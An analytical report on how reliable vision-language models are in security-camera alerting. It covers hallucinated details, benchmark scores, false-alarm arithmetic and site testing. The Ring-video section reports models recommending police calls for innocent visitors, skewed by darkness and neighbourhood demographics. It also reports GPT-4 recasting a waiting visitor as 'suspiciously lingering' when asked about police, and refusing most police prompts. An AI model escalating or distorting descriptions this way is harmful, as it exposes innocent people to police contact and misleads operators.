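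Some Google Home users reported invented names. According to Tom's Guide's *Google Home acting "pretty creepy" as users report fake identities*, one summary included "Michael was seen taking out trash" in a household with no Michael, and another identified a man who lived alone as a woman called Sarah. The reports are unverified Reddit posts, and a fault in face recognition could produce a wrong name as easily as the language model could. Google had not commented when the article appeared, though a moderator for the company had asked the second user for the clip.

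Other features also use these descriptions. Google's product page *gemini capabilities at home* describes a feature that gives written answers to questions about past footage. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reported that in 2026 Google began letting owners set household routines to start when Gemini recognises an event on camera, such as breaking glass. If an owner sets every light in the house to come on when the camera detects a fire, a misreading like the one in Houston could turn them all on before anybody looks at the video.

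### How accurate descriptions are in tests

To estimate how often descriptions are wrong, researchers need footage whose content they already know. *SurveillanceVQA-589K* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection of questions and reference answers about surveillance video. It contains 589,380 questions about 3,030 videos, which total 159 hours and are cut into about 31,500 clips. Some questions ask for a summary or for where things are. For clips with an abnormal event, others ask what happened, who was involved, what caused it and what followed.

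The team tested eight open models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Another language model, GLM-4-Flash, compared each answer with the reference and gave it up to 5 points on each of four criteria, such as factual accuracy and the order of events. LLaVA-Video-7B did best, averaging 3.02 in the paper's table. (The text gives 2.72, but the four component scores in the table average 3.02.) Its scores varied a lot by type of question.

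| Question about the clip | Normal clips | Abnormal clips |
|---|---|---|
| Where things are | 3.47 | 3.51 |
| Summary | 3.05 | 2.85 |
| Order of events | 2.85 | 2.77 |
| Description of the abnormal event | – | 2.76 |
| Type of abnormal event | – | 2.59 |
| Whether anything abnormal happened | – | 1.92 |
| What resulted from it | – | 1.81 |
| What caused it | – | 1.52 |

Every model scored below 2 on causes. This matters for written alerts because words such as "trying" and "casing" imply a motive. A model that is fairly good at locating things may be bad at judging motive, which is what an operator cares about most.

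A score of 3 out of 5 does not mean that 60% of the statements in an answer were correct. Liu and colleagues merged captions by human annotators with captions by LLaVA-Video-7B, and a language model then wrote the questions and reference answers from the result. The judge therefore marked the winning model, LLaVA-Video-7B, against answers based partly on its own captions. It led the runner-up by only 0.02 points, so the ranking at the top means little, but every model in the test scored lower on causes than on places.

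For each of 1,544 videos, Pereira and colleagues list the events, the people and objects involved, their visible attributes (such as clothing or colour) and the features of the location. A language model then checks which of these items a description mentions correctly. On average, five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters correctly mentioned 61.3% of the location features, 39.8% of the people and objects, 19.4% of their attributes and 12.2% of the events. Shoplifting was especially difficult because it may consist of one small hand movement, while explosions and arson were easier.

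An item scores zero whether the description gets it wrong or leaves it out, so the scores don't mean that 88% of the events in such descriptions are false. The lists average about 12 events and 38 people or objects per video, and no sensible alert would mention all of those. The figures do suggest that a reader can trust "in the car park" in an alert more than "a man", and "a man" more than "in a grey hood" or "reaching into a bag".

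The automatic scoring in this benchmark also needs some caution. Eight experts ranked descriptions of 60 videos, and the benchmark's score correlated with their rankings at 0.61, compared with 0.53 for the best rival measure. But the team reached 0.61 by giving double weight to people and objects, after trying several weightings on the same rankings. With equal weights, the correlation was 0.51, slightly below the rival's.

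All the models in these two tests are small, and the newest dates from 2025. Larger and newer models would probably score higher, but large companies' commercial systems made the same kinds of mistake in the home-camera cases.

Neither benchmark tests whether descriptions change with a person's apparent race. Such a test would need pairs of clips that match in everything else, including what the person is doing and holding. The co-occurrence results are a reason to run one, because a model that associates certain objects with trouble may also associate certain people with it. A model could have a good average score even if nearly all the weapons it invented appeared in descriptions of people from one group.

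### Scoring an alert claim by claim

Users can measure their own system's accuracy by splitting each alert into claims and checking each claim against the footage. For example, the alert "A man in a red jacket is pulling at the door of a silver car in the driveway" contains at least five claims: the person is a man, he wears a red jacket, he is pulling at a car door, the car is silver, and it is in the driveway. If the footage shows a woman in a dark coat pulling at the door of that car, the last three claims are right.

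A system that is usually right about individual claims can still produce many alerts that contain errors. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, an alert with five claims will be entirely correct 77% of the time (0.95⁵). That falls to 60% for an alert with ten claims and 36% for a daily summary with twenty. For 95% of five-claim alerts to be entirely correct, the system would need to be right on about 99% of claims.

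Errors are not really independent, though. If the "person" is a reflection, the jacket, the action and the sex are all wrong together, which concentrates the mistakes in fewer alerts. If 95% of claims are right, the share of five-claim alerts that are entirely right could be anywhere from 75%, if no alert contains two errors, to 95%, if wrong alerts are wrong in every claim. For ten claims, the range is 50% to 95%. The 77% and 60% that assume independence are therefore near the low end, and finding where a given system falls requires counting how many of its real alerts are entirely right.

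Reviewers need at least three verdicts, because the footage may support a claim, contradict it, or leave it open. If an alert describes a red jacket and the footage shows a dark coat, the footage contradicts the claim. A claim that the person is holding a crowbar may be harder to judge if their right hand is out of view. The reviewer cannot call it false, but it still counts as an invented detail. Reviewers should record words like "suspicious" separately, because such words have no clear verdict.

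Checking only what an alert states would reward vagueness. "A person is outside" could score 100% even if it leaves out that the person is carrying a shotgun. An alert about the car might have all five claims right but omit a second person keeping watch at the gate. Before reading the alert, a reviewer should therefore also list the facts an operator would need, then count how many of them the alert contains. The list by Pereira and colleagues is a step towards this, although it is far longer than an operator needs. Claims also differ in importance. A wrong car colour is a nuisance if a patrol is looking for the car, while an invented weapon could get somebody hurt, so a single percentage for all claims is not very informative.

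### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to make alerts shorter. If each claim is right 95% of the time, cutting an alert from ten independent claims to three raises the share of wholly correct alerts from 60% to 86%. The best details to cut are those that models often get wrong and operators seldom need, such as clothing brands, moods and guesses about purpose. But shortening alerts does not make the model better at recognising things, so even a very short alert such as "House on fire" can be wrong. Cutting too much also brings back the problem that written alerts were meant to solve. For example, Tuohy liked knowing whether the animal on her porch was a dog or a chicken, because she only needed to act if it was a chicken.

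Another approach is to replace the free sentence with fixed fields, such as subject, action, place and object in hand, each with a short list of permitted values. Software can prevent the model from writing anything else, which excludes details such as a festive atmosphere or an unknown person called Michael. Errors are also easier to count because every alert has the same fields. The restriction has to apply to the model's output. The FH Joanneum prototype restricted only the input, to a record with four fields, and its model still embellished occasionally.

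Every field needs a "cannot tell" value. Otherwise, a field for the object in a person's hand would force the model to invent an answer when the hand is out of view. Even with this option, the model may still choose "tool" for a shotgun. Fixed fields also leave out anything their designer didn't anticipate, and the ability to report such things is a large part of the case for VLMs.

A program can also compare the finished text with the detector's output and hold back any alert that mentions something the detector did not find. This would catch a person the language model added to a scene in which the detector found only a car. It would not help with most details, because a detector has no labels for red jackets or for pulling at a door handle. If the detector has no label for fire either, the absence of fire from its output is not evidence that there was no fire.

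This check also cannot catch the detector's own mistakes. Suppose that 100 alerts mention a person and that in 10 of them nobody was there. A separate detector that wrongly finds a person in 20% of empty scenes would expose about 8 of the 10 errors. In a detector-first pipeline, however, the VLM may have received each clip because the detector reported a person in it. If so, the detector's output matches all 100 alerts, and the check removes none of the errors. This arrangement is common. *MuST-VAD* (2026), which reviews systems that describe unusual events, notes that where these systems include a detector, it selects what the language model receives. To be of much use, the check should use a different detector, or at least different frames.

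Some research systems check or guide a VLM's descriptions with CLIP, the model Cerberus uses to filter frames. *The Evolution of Video Anomaly Detection* (2025), a survey, reports that LAVAD uses CLIP to clean up descriptions before a language model reasons about them, and that AnyAnomaly uses it to direct the VLM to the main content of the scene. CLIP can score a whole sentence against an image, which a detector cannot do. But like the VLM, it learned from images paired with text, so it may share some of the VLM's biases and give a high score to a description that wrongly reports a raccoon in an Australian garden.

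Retraining aims to remove the tendencies that cause errors. Zhang and colleagues propose VAD-DPO, which is based on direct preference optimisation. In this kind of training, developers give the model pairs of answers and adjust it to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. VAD-DPO builds its examples from pairs of clips that look similar but mean different things. In a hypothetical pair, one man unlocks a bicycle with a key and another cuts the lock. Since both clips contain a man, a bicycle and a lock, the model cannot get both right by associating those objects with theft or with normal use. The team reports better detection and reasoning on six benchmark datasets, especially where the right answer depends on the scene.

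Such training probably does less to prevent errors in reading the image itself. *Grounding Hallucination in Perceptual Processing via Calibration Direct Preference Optimization* argues that preference training has not yet dealt with degraded images, and security cameras routinely produce dark or blurred ones. Ordinary training on surveillance footage has also had modest effects. When Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on part of their collection, its average score rose from 2.60 to 2.74, but its score for recognising whether anything abnormal had happened fell from 1.85 to 1.58. Even the small average gain may be overstated, because clips from the same video could appear in both the training and test sets.

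Makers also ask customers to correct mistakes. After Whitwam told the system that the deer it reported were dogs, it reported fewer deer, and sometimes a deer that was "probably" just a dog. He found no instruction that stopped it from reporting people in an empty room. Google told him that it was investing heavily in better identification, and that subscribers with written alerts cannot switch off the description and keep the plain notice. To get the plain notices back, he would have had to move to a cheaper plan with half as many days of stored video.

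## Missed events and false alarms

Operators can check a wrong description against the footage, but they have no reason to check footage of an event that produced no alert. False alarms do harm more slowly, by taking up attention that operators need for real alerts. Published results differ on which of these errors vision-language models make more often. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small Alibaba model used in many of these studies, missed 80% of the abnormal videos in one test. In another, it raised a false alarm in 52% of all cases. The two tests used different questions and footage, which probably explains most of the difference.

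### When the answer is nearly always "normal"

Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, gave short surveillance clips to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model from 2025. They asked for a single digit, 1 for anomalous human behaviour and 0 for normal. The clips lasted one to three seconds and came from two public collections, ShanghaiTech and CHAD. The team wrote one prompt and had several chatbots write twelve more, some of them two sentences long and some a full specification. (The results carry labels such as "GPT instant medium", but these name the chatbot that wrote the prompt. No GPT model judged any footage.)

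The team then reran every prompt with an extra sentence listing the kinds of anomaly that the collection's makers had labelled. The table shows the best result on each collection and the same prompt's result without the list. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when precision and recall are both high.

| Footage | List of anomalies in the prompt | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
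| ShanghaiTech, 3-second clips | No | 4.5% | 100% | 0.09 |
| ShanghaiTech, 3-second clips | Yes | 53.3% | 81.2% | 0.64 |
| CHAD, 2-second clips | No | 2.1% | 92.9% | 0.04 |
| CHAD, 2-second clips | Yes | 33.6% | 90.2% | 0.48 |

The model hardly ever raised an alert without the list, and even with it missed almost half of the abnormal clips in one collection and two-thirds in the other. These results are the best of 39 combinations of prompt and clip length, picked after testing, so a site that had to choose its prompt beforehand would probably do worse. With one long prompt, the model found only 9% of the abnormal ShanghaiTech clips even when it had the list.

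The list probably helps because "anomalous" has a specific meaning in these collections. ShanghaiTech shows campus walkways, where a cyclist or skateboarder counts as abnormal. The prompt in the first two rows included an instruction to treat routine, everyday actions as normal, and cycling is one of those. Some of the missing recall therefore comes from differing definitions rather than a failure to see the bicycle. The labelling rule lowers recall further because a single abnormal frame makes the whole clip abnormal, even if the clip catches only the first instant of an event.

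The high precision also depends partly on the mix of clips in the test. If half of 1,000 clips were abnormal, recall of 53% and precision of 81% would mean about 267 correct alerts and 62 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 12%. On a real camera, abnormal clips are much rarer, so precision would be far lower.

Yao and colleagues write in their abstract that the models show high confidence while favouring "normal", and in their discussion they attribute the misses to a lack of "categorical confidence". The model returned only a 1 or a 0 and the paper reports no probabilities, so the results show how often the model answered "normal" but don't measure how confident it was.

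### The opposite result in a shop

*SmartEyes*, a 2026 AI conference paper by Chen, Lin and colleagues, describes a system that alerts shop staff when a customer takes something from a shelf. Someone first marks the shelf area on the camera image. A detector then tracks each person and saves two frames, one from when the person's outline first touches the shelf area and one from when it leaves. The vision-language model receives only these two frames and must decide whether the person's hand is holding a new item in the second.

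The team compared this system with plain Qwen2.5-VL-7B working on the raw video, using a public collection of shopping footage.

| | Right | False alarm | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38% | 52% | 10% |
| Full SmartEyes system | 82% | 16% | 2% |

Each row of the table adds up to 100%, so its figures are shares of all cases. A false-positive rate is a share of only the cases where nobody took anything, and a miss rate is a share of only those where somebody did. The plain model raised false alarms in 52% of cases and missed events in 10%, so between 52% and 90% of cases had no event. If both systems faced the same cases, the plain model's false-positive rate was therefore between 58% and 100%, and the full system's was between 18% and 31%. The full system's recall was between 80% and 96%.

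The abstract says the design reduced hallucination by 44%. The only matching figure in the results is the 44-percentage-point difference between 82% and 38% accuracy, which covers both missed events and false alarms. False alarms alone fell by 69%, from 52 to 16 per hundred cases. The paper doesn't give the number of cases, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement is due to chance.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested the same 7-billion-parameter model in *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models*. They gave it 32 frames from each video and asked whether the video was abnormal. On the 290 test videos of UCF-Crime, the collection of real crimes and accidents that VESSI also used, it caught 51% of the abnormal videos and raised no false alarms. On another collection, UBnormal, it caught 20%, with about one false alarm in 53 normal videos.

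Chen and colleagues blame the false alarms on redundant frames, which they think push the model to rely on what usually happens at a shelf instead of what is in the picture. That fits the co-occurrence study by Zhang and colleagues. But Kim and colleagues also gave the model many frames and found the opposite bias, so extra frames can't be the whole explanation. The SmartEyes experiment also changed the frames and the question together, so their effects can't be separated.

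The question put to the model seems at least as important. "Abnormal" is vague, and a model that has learned mostly from ordinary pictures can reasonably answer "no" unless something dramatic happens. "Has this person taken an item?" is more specific, and in a shop the likely answer is "yes". The footage has the same effect, because many of the normal videos in a crime collection look nothing like a crime, whereas a customer who touches a jar and puts it back looks much like one who keeps it.

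A developer can also choose how to trade missed events against false alarms. Kim and colleagues had separate steps judge the setting, the tracked people and objects, and the order of events. When a single "abnormal" verdict was enough to trigger an alert, recall on UCF-Crime rose from 51% to 69%, but there were about 7 false alarms in 150 normal videos. When all three verdicts had to agree, recall fell to 43% and the false alarms disappeared.

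### What a change of prompt does

*Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on the same UCF-Crime footage, using four prompts for each model: a two-sentence instruction, a longer instruction, a list of crimes with worked examples, and a request to reason step by step. The paper does not report false-positive rates, but they can be calculated from its other figures.

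| Model | Prompt | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Two sentences | 96% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Worked examples | 79% | 18% |
| InternVL3-2B | Two sentences | 34% | 8% |
| InternVL3-2B | Worked examples | 0.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Two sentences | 87% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Worked examples | 30% | 0% |

A site that ran Gemma with the two-sentence prompt would get a false alarm from every second normal video. InternVL3-2B with worked examples would produce almost no alerts, and it caught only one of 140 abnormal videos. On the same collection, Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from the best result among the untrained models to missing 70% of the events.

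The event categories in the prompts offer a simpler explanation for much of what Borodin and colleagues attribute to long prompts overwhelming small models. In the prompt with worked examples, the model was instructed to answer 1 only for six kinds of event, seen "with high confidence": abuse, fighting, car accidents, explosions or fire, shooting, and riots. That list leaves out burglary, robbery, shoplifting, stealing and vandalism, which make up 450 of the 950 crime videos in UCF-Crime, according to the counts that Cavasin and colleagues give. A model that followed the instructions exactly would have missed many of those videos. The step-by-step prompt contains the same six categories. Yao and colleagues found that naming the right events raises recall, and leaving them out seems to have lowered it here.

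In the benchmark, Video-LLaVA-7B was right on 1.6% of videos when given worked examples, while guessing would give about 50%. Reversing its answers would give 98% accuracy, higher than any other result in the paper. A scoring fault such as swapped labels seems more likely than a model that identifies crime almost perfectly but gives the opposite answer. The published figures also imply that most runs covered 252 of the 290 test videos, and the paper does not explain why.

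Prompts with examples also had mixed effects in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025). Four small open models described each video in a sentence, and a separate text classifier then chose the label that best followed from the description. On UCF-Crime, the team compared a prompt that lists the 14 possible labels with the same prompt plus four example pictures.

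| Model | False-positive rate, list only | With four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 69% |
| NVILA-8B | 5% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11% | 9% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 20% | 5% |

The paper describes this as a tendency towards more false positives, but the false-positive rate rose for two models and fell for two. The four examples show a shooting, a road accident, a fight and a theft. None shows a normal scene, which may be why Gemma began to label most normal footage as crime. The study did not test examples of harmless activity from the site's own cameras, which would be an obvious thing to try.

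With the list, the models picked the right label for only 27% to 35% of the UCF-Crime videos. Even this overstates their accuracy, because the team cut long videos into windows and counted a video as correct if any one window got the right label. A model could label different windows of the same video "robbery", "fighting" and "normal" and still be scored as correct, but an operator who received all three alerts would not call the system correct. The team also ran each experiment only once, so small differences between prompts may be noise.

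### Fights, and the cost of hiding faces

The four models did much better when Benschop and colleagues tested them on a narrower question, whether people in a video are fighting. On RWF-2000, a collection of real-world videos, accuracy was between 82% and 86%, and false-positive rates ranged from 8.5% to 24.5%. The lenient rule matters little here because the clips last only five seconds and fit into a single window.

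The team then repeated the test with three privacy filters. One blurs heads, another replaces faces with computer-generated ones, and a third replaces whole bodies. The reported accuracy is the average for fights and normal clips, so recall can be calculated from it. Each cell below gives recall, then the false-positive rate.

| Model | No filter | Blurred heads | Replaced bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
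| Gemma-3-4B | 93% / 20.5% | 94% / 31% | 92% / 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89% / 24.5% | 89% / 33.5% | 87% / 35.5% |
| NVILA-8B | 79% / 14% | 78% / 16% | 68% / 21.5% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 75% / 8.5% | 72% / 10.5% | 51% / 2% |

The paper reports mostly a modest drop in accuracy with the filter on, but the models had two quite different problems. Gemma and Qwen caught as many fights as they did without the filter and raised more false alarms. VideoLLaMA3 raised fewer false alarms when the filter replaced bodies, but it missed half the fights. Replaced bodies probably cause errors because the software draws the same person slightly differently from frame to frame, which makes movement jerky. A site that has to hide faces would do better to repeat its tests with the filter on than to subtract a few points from its unfiltered accuracy.

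### Training on the task

Borodin and colleagues also fine-tuned their three smallest models, training them further on 1,610 UCF-Crime videos, each labelled only as normal or abnormal. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

InternVL3-2B's recall with the longer instruction rose from 11% to 86%, with 2 false alarms in 112 normal videos. Gemma's recall with the two-sentence prompt stayed at about 95%, while its false-positive rate fell from 49% to about 17%. The wording of the prompt also mattered less afterwards. Gemma's F1 was 0.91 or 0.92 with all four prompts, compared with 0.68 to 0.82 before. InternVL3-2B still did poorly when asked to reason step by step.

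By contrast, the model in the earlier attempt by Liu and colleagues got worse at recognising whether anything abnormal had happened. They had trained it to answer many kinds of question in prose, whereas Borodin and colleagues trained theirs only to output 1 or 0. It isn't surprising that the narrower training did more to improve detection, but a model trained this way still needs something else to write the alert.

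The team took all its training and test videos from one collection. A model can learn what this collection's crime videos look like, including their picture quality and editing, and lose that advantage on a new camera. The paper therefore does not show that a model fine-tuned once would work at many sites. PEL4VAD, a conventional detector, reached 87% accuracy on UCF-Crime, compared with 91% for the fine-tuned InternVL3-2B. That gap is uncertain because PEL4VAD's figures are consistent with a test on all 290 videos, while InternVL's are consistent with a test on only 252.

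### Results for 2026 models

Nearly all the models discussed so far are small and date from 2025 or earlier. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were leading commercial models in spring 2026. The tests covered accidents, not crime. The models had to warn of harm before it happened, for example when an infant began to climb a crib rail.

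The benchmark has 481 videos that end in an accident and 259 safe ones, covering driving, healthcare, daily life and industry. A model receives a three-second window of video that moves forward 0.3 seconds at a time, and it decides at each step whether to warn. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave some warning before 94% of the accidents. But in only 31% of the videos, its first warning came when the danger was visible and there was still time to act. In only 20%, that well-timed warning also named the right danger, which was still a higher share than any other model achieved.

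Claude Opus 4.7 warned at least once in 47% of the safe videos. The rate was 82% for dashcam footage and 23% (35 of 154 clips) for home and surveillance footage, which is closer to the cameras this report covers. In the risky home and surveillance clips, its first warning was well timed 56% of the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that danger at home tends to look unusual in itself, such as open flames or a person at 2:30 in the morning, while traffic just before a crash looks like any other traffic.

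Among the 13 models, those that caught more accidents also tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of 0.64. Zhao and colleagues compare this to turning a single sensitivity setting up and down. That comparison overstates the link, because the correlation leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, so some models catch more accidents than others for a similar number of false alarms. However, no model caught a large share of the accidents while raising few false alarms.

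These figures don't apply directly to security alerts, because predicting an accident is harder than recognising a break-in under way. The scoring is also strict on safe clips, since a model has about 90 chances to warn during a 30-second clip and a single warning counts against it. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped to select the risky videos, which may have raised its own recall. The test is still evidence that larger and newer models raise false alarms. It appears to be the closest thing to a published error rate for 2026's leading models on surveillance footage, and no similar test covers theft or forced entry.

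Few sites could run such a model on every camera. The team estimated that Claude Opus 4.7 would cost up to $12,000 a day for one camera, and the fastest of the 13 models typically took 3.5 seconds to respond to each three-second window. For now, small models are the realistic choice for continuous monitoring, unless a detector first reduces the amount of footage sent to the large model.

### One day with 100 cameras

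The lowest false-positive rate in the fight test without filters was 8.5%. The following hypothetical example shows what that rate would mean in a control room.

Suppose a site has 100 cameras and the system makes one decision for each minute of video, or 144,000 decisions a day. Suppose also that 10 of these one-minute clips contain a real event. At VideoLLaMA3's 75% recall from the fight test, the system detects 7 or 8 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 8.5% of the other 143,990 clips, which is about 12,240 false alarms a day, or one every seven seconds. Precision is about 0.06%, or more than 1,600 false alarms for every correct alert.

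The next table keeps recall at 75% and changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 12,240 | 0.06% |
| 1% | 1,440 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 144 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 14 | 34% |

Fine-tuned InternVL3-2B raised 2 false alarms in 112 videos, which would place it between the first two rows. An operator would want a rate closer to the one in the last row, but no test described above has enough normal footage to show that a system can reach it.

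The illustration overstates the false alarms from real systems in some ways. The normal clips in a fight collection mostly show people, and an empty yard at night should be easier to classify. Software can merge repeated alerts about the same shadow into one. A detector-first pipeline also keeps most clips from reaching the VLM. If only 2% got through, including all the real events, a false alarm rate of 8.5% would mean about 245 false alarms a day and a precision of 3%. But those clips would contain people and movement, which a VLM is more likely to get wrong, so the rate might be higher. Real cameras also record spiders on the lens, fog and headlights, which may be rare in the test collections.

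The false alarm rate also depends on whether frames or whole videos are counted. In VESSI, Qwen2.5-VL gave a wrong "yes" on 0.07% of frames from normal videos. When Cavasin and colleagues counted whole videos instead, the model gave at least one wrong "yes" in 1.5% of cases, with one crime asked about at a time. The second figure is about 20 times the first, although the model, the footage and the mistakes are the same. A model with a low error rate per frame can therefore still produce many false alerts.

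### Testing a system on site

Error rates vary so much with prompts, footage and filters that each site needs its own figures. False alarms take fairly little work to measure, because almost no clips contain a real event and staff only have to review the clips that produced alerts.

If a test on *n* independent event-free clips produces no false alarms, the false-positive rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. With a false-positive rate of *p*, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. For 300 clips, the upper limit is about 1%.

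The rule makes the perfect scores above less reassuring. InternVL3-2B raised no false alarms in 112 normal videos, but its true rate could still have been as high as 2.7%, which in the illustration is almost 3,900 false alarms a day. To show that 100 cameras will produce no more than one false alarm an hour, a site would need to establish a rate below about 1 in 6,000, which would take a run of 18,000 clips with no false alarms. One false alarm in a run of *n* clips raises the upper limit on the true rate to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

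A hundred cameras can record 18,000 one-minute clips in three hours, but the rule assumes that the clips are independent, and clips from the same evening are not. If it doesn't rain that evening, none of the clips tests the system in rain. A moth that settles on a lens may set off forty alerts in a row, or none. Clips spread over several weeks that include bad weather, deliveries and a weekend are therefore much better evidence than the same number from one quiet night. A cautious tester could treat each camera's whole day as one trial. If sixty camera-days from different cameras and conditions then passed without a false alarm, the rule would put the share of camera-days with a false alarm below 5%.

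Missed events are harder to measure, because somebody would have to watch the footage that produced no alerts. Most sites will have to stage events instead, for example by having a colleague climb the fence at different times and in different clothes. The 3/*n* rule works here too. If the system catches all of 30 staged intrusions, its miss rate for intrusions of that kind is below about 10%, though real intruders may be harder to detect.

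Vendors tend to advertise only the percentage by which their product reduces false alarms. That percentage means little without the recall and the number of false alarms before and after. A 90% cut from 12,240 a day still leaves 1,224, and a system that never sends an alert cuts false alarms by 100%. If a filter reduces a site's false alarms from 1,000 to 100 a week and its correct alerts from 10 to 6, the vendor can truthfully claim 90% fewer false alarms and a fivefold gain in precision, even though the site now misses four real events a week that it used to catch.

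To support such a claim, a vendor would have to run the old and new systems on the same footage, from sites not used to tune the prompt or the model. It would have to fix the prompt and all thresholds before the test, define what counted as an event, and report each system's false alarms per camera per day alongside the events it caught. Whatever its faults, the SmartEyes comparison reports both false alarms and misses. NVIDIA's account of its filter for city cameras gives neither. A trial is likely to include too few real events. If a filter kept all of 10 real alerts in a trial, it could still be discarding about a quarter of them in the long run, and a few weeks at one site will seldom supply even 10.

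## Threat judgements, recommended actions and stated confidence

An alert can describe an event accurately and still contain the wrong recommendation. The footage is often enough to establish what happened, but whether to respond also depends on who the person is, what the site allows at that hour and the consequences of an unnecessary police call. Two people can therefore agree on everything a clip shows and disagree about whether to call anyone.

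Prompts often merge these questions. With one prompt, Borodin and colleagues asked a model whether a video showed "deviant, abnormal, or criminal behavior" and instructed it to apply its own knowledge of what is deviant. The model could reply only 1 or 0. A 1 might mean a burglary or a man asleep in a stairwell, and an operator would have to open the video to find out which.

### Ring videos and calls to the police

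Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, asked the two questions separately. They used 928 videos that Ring camera owners in the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas posted in 2019 on Neighbors, Amazon's neighbourhood-watch app. Each video shows one person and lasts less than a minute. Paid annotators found an actual or attempted theft or break-in in 39.4% of the videos. In the rest, the person waits at the door, leaves at once or talks to the resident.

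GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet each received up to ten still frames per video and a sentence saying that the camera had recorded "an unfamiliar person near someone's home". One prompt asked whether a crime was happening, and another whether the police should be called. The team ran each prompt three times per video. The percentages below are calculated from the published response counts and exclude GPT-4's refusals to answer.

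| Model | Reported a crime when there was one | Recommended police when there was a crime | Recommended police when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.4% | 38.9% | 11.9% |
| Gemini | 0% | 57.9% | 38.5% |
| Claude | 17.3% | 46.6% | 43.0% |

The models rarely reported a crime, yet Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police in about four in ten responses to videos that showed no crime. GPT-4 appears much less likely to do so, but it refused 2,246 of the 2,784 prompts about calling the police, so its figures cover only the minority it answered.

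A model can answer "no crime" and still recommend a call without contradicting itself. A resident might reasonably report someone who tries door handles before anything has gone missing. But if the models had reasoned this way, they should at least have recommended calls more often for videos with a crime. Of Claude's recommendations to call the police, 41% concerned a video with a crime, barely more than the 39% expected from picking videos at random. The figure was 49% for Gemini and 60% for GPT-4.

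Gemini recommended calling the police more often for people who came to the door and left straight away (65%) than for people breaking into a home (57%). Claude did so more often for people waiting at the door (46%) than for people breaking into a car (42%).

Changing the question could also change the description. When asked about a crime in one video, GPT-4 described a person standing near a door and reading some papers. It described the same person as "suspiciously lingering" and going through what looked like somebody else's mail when asked whether to call the police. Annotators had labelled the person as a visitor waiting for an answer. An operator who received the second description would have no reason to suspect that asking for a recommendation had influenced it.

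The models also disagreed with one another. GPT-4 and Gemini gave different types of response to 30% of the videos, Gemini and Claude to 65%, and GPT-4 and Claude to 77%. This is partly because Claude often hedged, and the team counted "ambiguous" as a separate type from "yes" and "no". In one theft case, Claude wrote that it was hard to decide but then advised notifying the authorities. The team counted that reply as ambiguous, so the table probably understates how often an operator would have read advice to call the authorities.

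### Night and neighbourhood

Jain and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a video changed the chance that a model would recommend calling the police, with the other features held constant. Night raised that chance by 33 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-4, night had about four times the effect of theft, which raised the chance by only 12 points compared with waiting at the door. Some extra caution at night is sensible, but a system this sensitive to darkness would be more likely to recommend calling the police on harmless people, such as a nurse coming home from a late shift.

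GPT-4 and Gemini recommended calling the police less often in census tracts (small statistical areas) with a higher share of white residents. If the paper codes that share from 0 to 1, as the size of the coefficients suggests, GPT-4 would be about 9 percentage points less likely to recommend calling the police in a tract with 80% white residents than in one with 50%, and Gemini about 5 points less likely. Claude showed the same tendency, but its result could be due to chance. The prompts did not mention location, so any real effect must have come from the pictures, perhaps from the houses, gardens or streets they showed.

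The neighbourhood finding is a good reason to test current systems, but it is limited evidence of bias and can't be used to estimate how biased they are. Without the statistical controls, Gemini recommended calling the police for 65% of crime videos from majority-white areas and 52% from other areas, the reverse of the result with controls. For videos without a crime, no model's recommendations differed significantly between the two kinds of area. GPT-4's estimate is based on about 540 answers to 257 videos. The subject's skin tone didn't make any model more likely to recommend calling the police, though Gemini hedged more often about people with darker skin.

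The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its models date from 2023 and early 2024, and they received still images without sound. Owners had chosen to post these videos, so even the innocent visitors had probably looked suspicious to somebody. Crime is also far rarer on an ordinary doorstep than in these videos. If one visit in 100 were a crime and Gemini's rates stayed the same, only about 1.5% of its recommendations to call the police would involve a crime.

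The study also lacks a human comparison. Its authors suspect that residents would call the police less often than Gemini and Claude recommended, but they did not ask any residents. *EgoNormia* (2025) compared people with models on multiple-choice questions about proper behaviour in everyday first-person videos. People scored 92% and the best model 54%. The questions cover matters such as politeness and personal space, so the gap may be different for judgements about strangers at a door.

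### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Ring study with newer models. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) still cites the study for the claim that models apply social norms inconsistently.

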